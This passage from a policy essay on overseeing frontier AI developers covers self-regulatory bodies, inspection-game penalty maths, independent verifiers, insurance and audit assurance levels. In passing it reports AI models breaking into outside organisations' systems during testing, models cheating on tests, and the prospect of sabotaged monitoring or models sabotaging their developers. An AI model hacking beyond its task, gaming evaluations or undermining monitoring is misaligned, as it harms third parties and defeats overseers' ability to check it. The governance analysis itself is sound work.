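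The approach is demanding for regulators. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that officials have to intervene at several stages, and that people disagree about what good management is. An inspector can check a temperature log in minutes, but judging whether a developer has looked hard enough for signs of sabotage by its own model takes rare expertise. An inspector without that expertise would probably just check that the right documents exist.

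### Captured regulators and empty threats

Officials who spend years in friendly conversation with a few companies may come to see problems as the companies do, which is called capture. The enforcement pyramid increases this risk because persuasion depends on a good relationship. Capture can happen without bribery, as it did when FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists.

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy was to add a third party, a public-interest group that would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and be able to take a company to court if the regulator would not. This is harder to arrange in AI than in workplace safety, for example, because the group's staff would need access to information that could help an attacker or a competitor, which would give a developer a defensible reason to keep them out.

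A regulator can also have a penalty so severe that nobody expects it to be used, so the middle of the pyramid may matter more than the top. Suppose a developer would gain $200 million by releasing a model before finishing the tests its rules require, and the regulator's only penalty is to ban the model, which would cost the company $10 billion. Because hospitals, banks and the government may depend on the model, the company puts the chance of a ban at 1%. Its expected penalty is $100 million, which is less than it would gain, so it releases the model. A $500 million fine with a 50% chance of being imposed would have an expected cost of $250 million, which is enough to deter the company.

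Another weakness of the pyramid is that it relies on the regulator trying a warning and learning from how the company responds. If the first serious violation could be catastrophic, the regulator has to start much higher up the pyramid, for example by requiring approval in advance.

### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

The record suggests six conditions that help self-policing work. None of them guarantees success, and nuclear power did not fully meet them all.

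| Condition | US nuclear power after 1979 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies share one another's fate | Holds | Partly holds |
| Others can see violations | Partly holds | Fails |
| Harm is gradual or reversible | Partly holds | Fails for the worst harms |
| Companies are few and deal with each other repeatedly | Holds | Holds, for now |
| Internal checkers have protection | Partly holds | Partly holds |
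| A credible outside sanction exists | Holds | Partly holds |

AI developers do suffer somewhat for one another's accidents. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026), and few members of the public distinguish carefully between the companies. But most nuclear utilities in the 1980s were monopolies in their own territories, so they gained no customers from a neighbour's trouble and lost none by helping. AI companies compete for customers. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, some of its users promised to switch to Anthropic. Because an AI company can gain from a rival's setback as well as suffer from it, their shared reputation is a much less reliable incentive to police one another than it was for the utilities.

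Visibility is the condition AI most clearly fails to meet. Nuclear operators log every emergency shutdown, and the NRC stations its own inspectors at the plants. By contrast, some organisations that OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into during testing never noticed the intrusions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026). OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity in the Hugging Face case only after the victim had gone public. Outside assessors working inside AI companies could help a great deal, but so far they work only where a company has invited them. The other conditions depend on visibility, because rivals and regulators cannot respond to a violation that nobody has seen.

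A serious nuclear accident is neither gradual nor easily reversible, so strictly speaking nuclear power fails the third condition too. But the industry had the advantage of small, countable failures that gave warning of large ones, and the accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor without killing anyone. AI companies have also had recoverable accidents, including the 2026 break-ins. However, the danger thresholds exist for events such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control, after which an industry may have no chance to reform itself.

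AI has few frontier developers, which favors self-policing. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, expects a self-regulatory body to have perhaps a dozen members, and notes that every major frontier developer except xAI already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. A dozen companies can watch one another, and a company that cheats can expect to need its rivals' cooperation later. That expectation could change quickly if one company thought it was about to win the race outright.

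Internal checkers have some legal protection, such as SB 53's for certain safety staff, but their companies can still ignore them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A rule against firing the people who gave those warnings would not have made the executives heed them. Nuclear workers have had federal whistleblower protection since 1978, but they could also talk to the institute's inspectors.

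The US government has shown that it can impose outside sanctions on AI developers. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes how, in 2026, the government used export controls to make Anthropic disable a newly released model, Fable 5, and then put similar pressure on OpenAI, before lifting both restrictions after informal negotiations. But a penalty encourages good behaviour only if companies can tell what would trigger it, and improvised decisions make that hard to predict.

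Six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord in September. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu. The one-page document asks for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. PYMNTS notes that it carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. The polluters Short and Toffel studied kept their promises when inspectors were watching them and their competitors, but the accord provides no inspectors.

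### A financial regulator as a model for AI

One proposal is a supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members while a government agency oversees it. This would supply the missing sanction while leaving much of the work to the industry. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers. Its authority goes well beyond that of the nuclear institute, which has never had legal power over its members.

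Brokerage firms have to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) to trade securities with the public, and more than 3,000 are members. Their fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget. FINRA examines, investigates and fines firms, and can permanently ban them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reviews FINRA's rules and can change them. A firm that loses a case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

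Thomas proposed an AI version in April 2026, and Google adopted the idea in June. In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own plan, under which independent technical experts would review models and the industry would pay. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all praised it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) cites a later Bloomberg report that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a similar plan under the SEC.

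In Thomas's more detailed July design, any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations would have to follow the rules. Independent governors would outnumber industry ones by two or three. The body's examiners would audit developers throughout a model's life, and even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests before deployment. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the government supervisor could write one itself. This last provision resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, since the industry can regulate itself only as long as it does so adequately.

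Thomas would also strengthen the position of safety staff inside each company. Developers would appoint safety officers to a shared committee with direct access to the body's board. Officers who signed off on evaluations might need a licence from the body. They could lose that licence for approving a bad test, or use it to find work elsewhere after refusing to approve one. Such a licence could have helped Boeing's authorised employees, who depended on the company for promotion.

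Thomas argues that common rules would end the race to the bottom, because no company would fall behind by investing in safety. That is true only up to the required minimum, which would depend on what the members were willing to accept. A company that wanted to do more would still pay for it alone. Foreign companies would need certification to sell their models in the United States, but an American body could not inspect how they developed them.

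The obvious worry is that a dozen rich members would capture an AI body set up to police them, and there are warnings from finance. In 1994, evidence emerged that Nasdaq dealers had been avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their profits on each trade high. The SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on governing boards. Bernie Madoff ran an enormous fraud from inside a regulated firm for many years before it collapsed in 2008. Thomas replies that Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers, whereas the public would be watching every member of an AI body. That scrutiny helps with fraud by one member, but less if all the members quietly prefer an easier test.

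The body might also come under more government control over time. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes how the SEC gradually took more control of the financial self-regulators, moving from "holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room". Cato largely sees this as a warning, but it may reassure someone who doubts that AI companies can police themselves, because the government could start with light oversight and take over if that failed.

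Under the Constitution, American courts also limit how far Congress can hand regulatory power to private bodies, so Thomas would have the supervisor approve every new rule. Approval takes time, though, and speed is one of the main reasons for letting the industry write the rules.

The Trump administration circulated a draft executive order to create such a body, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Thomas thinks the president could sponsor a voluntary version without Congress and make compliance a condition of selling AI to the government. But only legislation could make every frontier developer join and give the body's rules the force of law. Until then, a developer that found the rules too strict could leave.

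## How much outside checking is needed, and who should pay for it?

A rule restrains a developer only if the developer is likely to lose more than it gains by breaking it. How often an outsider has to check therefore depends on the size of the penalty and how good the outsider is at finding violations. Economists study this with the inspection game, a mathematical model in which one party chooses whether to violate a rule and another chooses whether to check.

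Suppose a developer gains b by breaking a safety rule. An inspector examines the decision with probability q and, on examining it, finds the violation with probability d. The developer then loses F. Its expected loss is q × d × F, so it complies when:

q × d × F > b

The developer in the earlier example could gain $200 million by releasing a model before finishing its tests, an invented figure but a plausible one for a company with billions in revenue. If the inspector finds half of the violations it looks for and the penalty is $900 million, the developer complies once q passes 200/(0.5 × 900), or about 0.44.

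Here q is the chance that someone examines a particular decision, so a yearly audit does not make q equal to 1. If a developer makes six risky decisions a year and an auditor has time to examine two of them closely, chosen at random, q is 0.33 and the developer will still cheat. Examining three raises q to 0.5, which is enough to deter cheating.

### Why some violations persist

Inspectors also have limited budgets. Suppose an inspection costs c, the developer commits a violation with probability p, an inspection finds an existing violation with probability d, and finding it prevents harm worth H. An inspection then prevents p × d × H of harm on average, so it is worth doing only when that exceeds c.

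If the developer always complied, inspections would find nothing and the inspector would stop paying for them. The developer could then cheat safely. But if it always cheated, the inspector would always check, and cheating would no longer pay. The only equilibrium is one in which both sides are unpredictable, and each is indifferent between its two options:

- The developer is indifferent when q = b/(d × F).
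- The inspector is indifferent when p = c/(d × H).

If an inspection costs $10 million and finding a violation prevents $1 billion of harm, the developer violates the rules 2% of the time and the inspector checks 44% of the time.

The fine does not appear in the formula for p. If it doubled to $1.8 billion, the inspector would respond by halving the inspection rate to 22%, so the developer would still violate 2% of the time. In 1990, the political scientist George Tsebelis drew the same conclusion about crime and policing. Better detection does reduce violations. If d rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the violation rate would fall to 1.25%, and the inspector could also check less often.

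A legislature can avoid this result by fixing the inspection rate in law. If inspectors had to examine half of all risky decisions regardless of what they had found before, the developer in the example would always comply. Such a law would be politically difficult to sustain, because the state would be paying for years of inspections that found nothing, and someone would eventually propose cutting them to save money.

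The violation rate also falls as the harm grows. If each discovery prevented $100 billion of harm, it would be worth checking until the developer violated only 0.02% of the time. This assumes the inspector counts harm to the whole public, not just the effect on its own budget.

### Are the fines large enough?

California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. With d at 0.5, the expected loss is at most $500,000 even if an inspector examines every decision. No inspection rate would deter the developer that stands to gain $200 million, since the penalty would have to exceed $400 million. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is also far too little.

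The EU's AI Act is much harsher. Its maximum fine for the provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in turnover, that is $900 million.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would fine developers up to $1 million per violation and count each day as a separate violation, so a developer that broke its own safety framework for a month could owe $30 million. The table compares these penalties, assuming that inspectors find half of the violations they look for.

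| Penalty | F | Largest gain it could deter if inspectors examined everything | Inspection rate needed to deter a $200 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | None is enough |
| FRONTIER Act (July bill), one violation lasting 30 days | $30 million | $15 million | None is enough |
| EU AI Act, company with $30 billion in turnover | $900 million | $450 million | 0.44 |

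These are maximum fines, and a regulator may well impose less. If the developer expected a European fine of only $300 million, its expected loss would be $150 million even if every decision were inspected, so it would cheat.

Besides the fine, an official finding that a company broke the law can drive away customers and help people who sue it. Under SB 53, the publicity from such a finding probably matters more than the fine. However, xAI released a model that had failed the company's own published honesty test, which suggests that some companies can tolerate bad publicity.

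### When the penalty is a delay

Delaying a release can cost a developer far more than most fines. If a new model would earn $20 million a day in profit, a 45-day delay costs $900 million, the same as the European fine in the example. A 90-day delay costs $1.8 billion, and an inspection rate of 22% would then be enough to deter the $200 million violation.

Unlike a fixed fine, a delay also becomes a larger penalty as competition intensifies. A developer then has more to gain by skipping tests, but more to lose if a regulator makes it wait while rivals sell their models.

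The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. An order would require evidence of imminent danger, so the secretary could not use one just to punish a company for skipping its tests.

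*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require approval before advanced models are released. A developer could not start earning from a model until it had finished its tests, so it would gain very little by skipping them. The requirement would do less about internal deployment, because a developer can benefit from using a model without selling it.

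Severe penalties become a problem when inspectors make mistakes. Suppose an inspection wrongly finds a violation at a compliant developer with probability f. That developer now expects to lose q × f × F despite having done nothing wrong, so complying pays only when:

q × (d − f) × F > b

If f is 0.1, a $900 million penalty deters the violation only when the inspection rate is at least 56%, up from 44%. If inspectors accused careful and careless developers equally often, no penalty, however large, would encourage care. Since tests of AI models are still unreliable, a regulator needs good evidence before imposing large penalties, and developers need a fair way to appeal.

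### Do more inspections change behaviour?

Some of the best evidence on inspections comes from California's workplace safety agency, which randomly selected some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection. In a 2012 article in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Relative to the others, injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections cost jobs or drove companies out of business. They estimated that each inspection saved about $355,000 in medical costs and lost wages over five years.

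American workplace safety fines are usually only a few thousand dollars, so the inspection game would predict little effect. One likely explanation is that the inspectors pointed out hazards that managers had missed or kept putting off. This matters for AI because OpenAI's failures before the Hugging Face break-in were at least partly failures to notice problems. An inspection can help a company that wants to be safe, even if the fine is trivial.

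An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, was less encouraging. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator, which roughly doubled its inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants. They reported in *Econometrica* in 2018 that the extra inspections improved compliance only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues' explanation was that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. The regulator reserved its severe penalties for extreme polluters, and its officials were good at guessing which plants those were. When officials chose where to go, they might make ten visits a year to a plant they expected to be among the dirtiest, while half of all plants got less than one. The extra inspections were assigned at random, so they mostly reached plants that were unlikely to face severe penalties. The researchers estimated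 that inspections the officials chose themselves reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

The two studies are compatible, because inspections in California often gave workplaces attention they would not otherwise have had, while officials in Gujarat were already visiting the plants that mattered most. An AI regulator has so few companies to watch that it hardly needs to choose between them, but it must decide which models, training runs and security controls to examine, and it needs the freedom to return to whatever looks suspicious. A law that only required more audits a year could easily lead to audits of the wrong things.

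### What happened when plants chose their own auditors

The same four economists ran another experiment in Gujarat, this time on private auditors, and published the results in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2013. The state required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system, and the other 233 got a new one with these features:

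- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but back-checks showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not simply come from hiring better people.

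The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. This was modest compared with the differences between plants, but most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Gujarat adopted random auditor assignment in 2015.

In the inspection game, a dishonest auditor lowers d. If 59% of plants broke the limit and auditors reported only 7% of plants, they reported at most 12% of the violators. At that rate, even a $900 million fine with an audit of every decision in the AI example gives an expected loss of $107 million, which is not enough to deter a $200 million gain. If 80% of the false passes disappeared, d would rise to about 0.82, and auditing 27% of decisions would be enough. So a regulator may achieve more by making its auditors honest than by doubling the number of audits.

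The experiment introduced these changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Pollution is also relatively easy to check, because a second person can put a probe in the same chimney. When two evaluators disagree about an AI model, one of them may be dishonest, or they may have prompted it differently. Back-checks on AI auditors would therefore work best for facts that are recorded, such as whether monitoring was running and whether a test took place before launch.

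### Licensed private verifiers

Several governments are considering or have begun setting up systems in which private organisations would do much of the checking. The idea goes back to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, a 2019 paper by Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Under their proposal, a government sets the results it wants, such as an acceptable rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Every AI company must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to find better and cheaper methods. Hadfield and others now usually call such bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

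*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version in which a developer that meets a private body's standards gets protection from lawsuits over what customers do with its models. Ball, a policy analyst, thinks a central agency would adapt too slowly and wants several bodies to try different approaches. The bodies would oversee the whole company, including models it uses internally, because individual models change too quickly to be a sensible unit for regulation.

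The protection from lawsuits gives developers a reason to join, but it also removes some of the pressure liability puts on them. A protected company has less reason to take a useful precaution that the standard doesn't mention.

California passed a milder version in September 2026. The signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria for IVOs by the start of 2028, but no developer has to use one. If someone sues a developer, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) reports that Connecticut's pilot scheme lets the state approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

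The July text of the FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest companies, at two levels. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, with revenue above $50 million, would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. One that has spent at least $10 billion, with revenue above $5 billion, would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework is good enough.

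An IVO could demand unredacted records and interviews with staff. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

For less urgent problems, the IVO would recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. The July text itself sets no fine for rejecting the advice, but it requires officials to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. An IVO's power over an unwilling company would depend heavily on those rules.

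Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, defend the bill. They point out that the public learned about the summer's break-ins largely because the companies disclosed them, and that no independent institution could have discovered the break-ins or required the companies to report them. They also argue that regular demand for verification would build up expertise outside the developers, which now employ most of the people who have it. In their view, organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already have much of the necessary skill, but there is no system that requires and rewards independent evaluation.

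Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, and Ball was a fellow there. Fathom sponsored SB 813, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill noted that the group hoped to become a certifying body. Fathom might therefore end up doing the work it wants the law to require, though that does not make the argument wrong.

### Would verifiers be lenient?

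The main objection is that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as the plants in Gujarat did. Weil, a law professor, compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that issued securities could choose whichever agency gave the best rating, so the agencies had a reason to be generous. If verifiers compete for developers' business, the most lenient one could likewise get the most clients.

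California's law and the FRONTIER Act both try to limit the problem. Under SB 813, a developer may pay an IVO market rates but may not make any payment depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act sets the same condition for its yearly audits and would have officials write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs. But a developer can still choose not to renew a strict verifier's contract the next year without breaking these rules.

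Supporters of IVOs reply that the government would revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Under the July text, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Weil answers that officials would need enough expertise to check the verifiers' judgments, and that a government with that expertise would have less reason to use private verifiers.

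Weil is right that the government would need experts, but it would need fewer than if it did all the audits itself. The FRONTIER Act would let officials order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings, similar to the back-checks in Gujarat. Reproducing a few findings takes much less work than doing every audit.

The small number of frontier developers is a more serious difficulty. Suppose a verifier has n equally valuable clients. An honest but unwelcome report loses it one client, while a false pass loses it all n if officials find out, because they revoke its licence. If they find out with probability r, honesty pays when:

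r × n > 1, or r > 1/n

A verifier with 20 clients has reason to stay honest if officials would catch more than 5% of false passes, but for a verifier with two clients, they would have to catch more than 50%. If three verifiers split six large developers equally, each would have only two clients, and adding more verifiers would make the problem worse. The competition among verifiers that Hadfield and Ball want therefore suits an industry with many companies better than one with a handful. Verifiers could reduce the problem by also working for smaller AI companies or in other industries.

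A simpler solution is for someone other than the developer to choose the verifier. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay the verifiers. Developers could still supply the money. A levy of $50 million a year on each of six developers would raise $300 million a year, and each developer's share would be about half a percent of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's 2025 spending. Taxpayers would not have to pay, and verifiers would not lose income for being strict.

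Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because a new team might take months to understand a developer's systems and each change of team would spread secrets more widely. A fund could instead appoint a verifier for a non-renewable term of, say, three years. The verifier would have time to learn about the company but no reason to please it in the hope of another contract. Developers would probably want the right to object to a verifier on security grounds, and a neutral body would have to decide whether the objection was genuine.

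In late 2026, developers still choose their own auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force (for "super intelligence") set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. That will quickly put more auditors inside more companies, but developers can avoid hiring the strictest ones.

### Who checks the auditors?

Financial auditing went through a crisis over conflicts of interest in 2001, when the energy company Enron collapsed. The year before, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, mainly consulting. Congress responded by restricting the other services that auditors could sell to their audit clients and creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the board is funded through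 compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers.

The board's staff reported that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks many of these audits because they look risky, so the typical audit is probably better, but careful auditing was still not routine after two decades of inspection.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) want a comparable body for AI, mainly because the technology changes so fast. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, they argue that fixed standards can do harm, because a company can pass an obsolete test and call itself safe. A standard for testing ChatGPT when it appeared in late 2022 would have been badly out of date a year later, after OpenAI had replaced the underlying model and added images. The proposed board would keep revising the methods, and auditors would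 examine how a company trains and manages its models as well as the finished product.

California's AB 1405, which the governor signed together with SB 813, requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out audits needed for compliance with state law (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). The law also sets standards for auditors' independence and integrity (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade association warned that California was setting up its own system before national and international standards were ready.

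An overseer also has to decide what to reward. In *Both Eyes Open*, a 2023 paper on regulatory markets, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han compared two ways for a government to pay private regulators. They used evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually copy the most successful strategies.

A "bounty" pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour, which repeats the problem in the inspection game. When strict regulators deter companies from unsafe behaviour, they have nothing left to catch, so they lose their income and stop investing in better tests. Companies notice and become careless again.

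Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays the regulator unless it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have found. The regulator still earns its fee when all the companies it oversees are safe, so it can afford to stay alert.

The FRONTIER Act's licensing rule has a similar effect, since a verifier keeps its licence until officials find a failure it missed. But both schemes work only if someone discovers the failure, and the first evidence of a rare catastrophe could be the catastrophe itself. Officials would have to look for missed problems before then, by repeating assessments and investigating smaller incidents.

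The July text also gives verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, perhaps few organisations would accept the work, because a single disaster could ruin them. But with this much immunity, a careless verifier would risk little beyond its licence and reputation.

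### Should insurers do the checking?

Weil instead proposes requiring every frontier developer to carry liability insurance. An insurer that wrongly judged a developer safe would have to pay for the resulting harm, so it would have a strong reason to judge accurately. It could employ the same specialists as an IVO, charge careless developers more, and refuse to renew a policy until a company fixed a problem. The developer would pay for the checking through its premiums.

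Weil points to the history of Underwriters Laboratories, a private organisation that certifies electrical products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when faulty wiring burned buildings down. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, and the organisation's supporters often cite it as proof that tests funded this way can be honest. But Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt.

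AI customers have a weaker interest in protecting strangers. Miles Brundage, whose institute promotes independent audits, told Fortune that large businesses might demand audits before buying a model (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). They would mainly want to know whether the model worked and whether it posed risks to them. An insurer that covers harm to third parties has a reason to ask about risks to other people.

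Insurers can also capture benefits that no single company would pay for. An article published by LawAI, and written by someone who works for an AI insurance company, gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the neighbouring houses. The owner ignores that benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole street takes it into account. Likewise, an insurer of several AI developers would gain from a security improvement that they all shared.

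Insurance can also make a judgment-proof developer more careful. The company in the earlier example, which would lose $50 billion in a catastrophe, spent about $1.6 billion on safety and left a 2% risk. If the law made it buy another $50 billion of cover, at a premium that accurately reflected its risk, it would act as if it had $100 billion to lose. It would spend ln(10), or about $2.3 billion, and halve the risk to 1%. But a company that bore the full social loss of $5,000 billion would leave a risk of only 0.02%, so the insured company's risk would still be 50 times too high.

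The calculation assumes the insurer can see how careful the developer is. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers usually cannot. They don't know which models their customers run or whether the controls customers describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed good ways to verify their customers' security. So they could price the risk but did little to reduce it. Insurers have also sometimes set premiums too low to win customers.

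Freedman and Hadfield think verification has to come first, because insurers need a trusted assessment before they can offer cover. Weil replies that insurers have covered satellites and nuclear reactors without long records of past losses, charging more where they were unsure. The two proposals could work together, with an insurer choosing and paying the verifier. The verifier would then work for a company that loses money if the verdict is too generous.

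Weil accepts that insurance cannot deal with the worst cases. An insurer could not pay for a catastrophe costing trillions, so it would have no more reason than a paid auditor to worry about one. He suggests requiring insurers to disclose their risk assessments and making them liable for false ones. He also suggests that frontier developers share the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators already do for reactor accidents. This would give each developer a reason to watch the others.

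He also wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, based on the catastrophe the company's carelessness could have caused. If a careless developer caused $10 million of damage in an incident that had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the court could add $1 billion. The company could pay $1 billion but not $1 trillion, and it would pay before any catastrophe happened. But the court would have very little evidence for estimating the probability of catastrophe, and if the true figure were one in 100,000, the right addition would be only $10 million.

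## What can outside auditors find out about an AI developer?

What outside auditors can find out about an AI developer depends mostly on what it shows them. An auditor who can only send questions to a finished model may learn that it can help with a cyberattack, but won't learn that staff are using a more dangerous model or that the chief executive overruled the safety team. During 2026 a few outsiders saw far more. METR, which probably saw the most, twice found fault with Anthropic's account of its own risks.

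### What does an auditor need to see?

An auditor needs several versions of the model. The version customers use has filters that block dangerous requests, so the auditor also needs one without filters to find out what would happen if they failed. The model's written reasoning also helps, because it can reveal that the model is cheating on a test.

The developer's internal test results are much more useful if the auditor can repeat some of the tests. Otherwise a company could run ten tests and show the auditor only the three most flattering results.

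Records of internal deployment show which models staff use, what those models can access, and what the monitoring has caught. Computing records can reveal undisclosed training runs. If a company used 100 units of computing power and can account for only 80, the auditor should ask about the other 20.

Security practice matters because a company may protect its public product well but leave the servers that store the model weights exposed. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters the auditor had tested.

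The auditor also needs to see how the company made its safety decision. Minutes, sign-offs and interviews can show whether anyone objected to a release and what happened to the objection.

Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor makes a correct finding about one part of a company and wrongly applies it to the whole. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, because an audit can go out of date, as the FAA's assessment of MCAS did.

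### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues call their four levels AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (AAL-1) | Weeks or a few months of querying one system, plus some internal documents | The system showed no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
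| Moderate (AAL-2) | Months, with partial access to models' internals, decision records and staff in several teams | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| High (AAL-3) | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed large training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties |
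| Very high (AAL-4) | Continuous checks of chips and logs, unannounced inspections, and several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying hard to cheat | Completely new ways of cheating |

The biggest change is from moderate to high assurance. With moderate assurance, auditors can catch carelessness and selective reporting of favorable results, but they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. With high assurance, they should also catch most deception.

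Brundage and colleagues guess that limited assurance would cost $300,000–$600,000 per audit, moderate assurance $1 million or more per audit, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A leading developer could easily afford this, since even $5 million is only about 0.05% of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent in 2025. The harder problem is that some of the methods don't exist yet. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected moderate assurance to become feasible by mid-year and thought that, with enough investment, high assurance might follow in early 2027 and very high assurance late that year. They recommended limited assurance for all frontier AI and, as a near-term goal, moderate assurance for the most advanced developers.

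Auditing practice in late 2026 is somewhere between limited and moderate. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release, using five tasks and ten business days of access. METR examined whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research, but not whether the company had complied with any threshold. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

METR's assessment of Anthropic that autumn went much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for more than eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Its access was close to what moderate assurance requires, but METR used it mainly to answer one question about the pace of research. Nobody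 seems to have done a high-assurance audit.

### A trial at four companies

The broadest trial of deep access covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies also told METR how their staff used AI, how they monitored it, and how fast it was improving.

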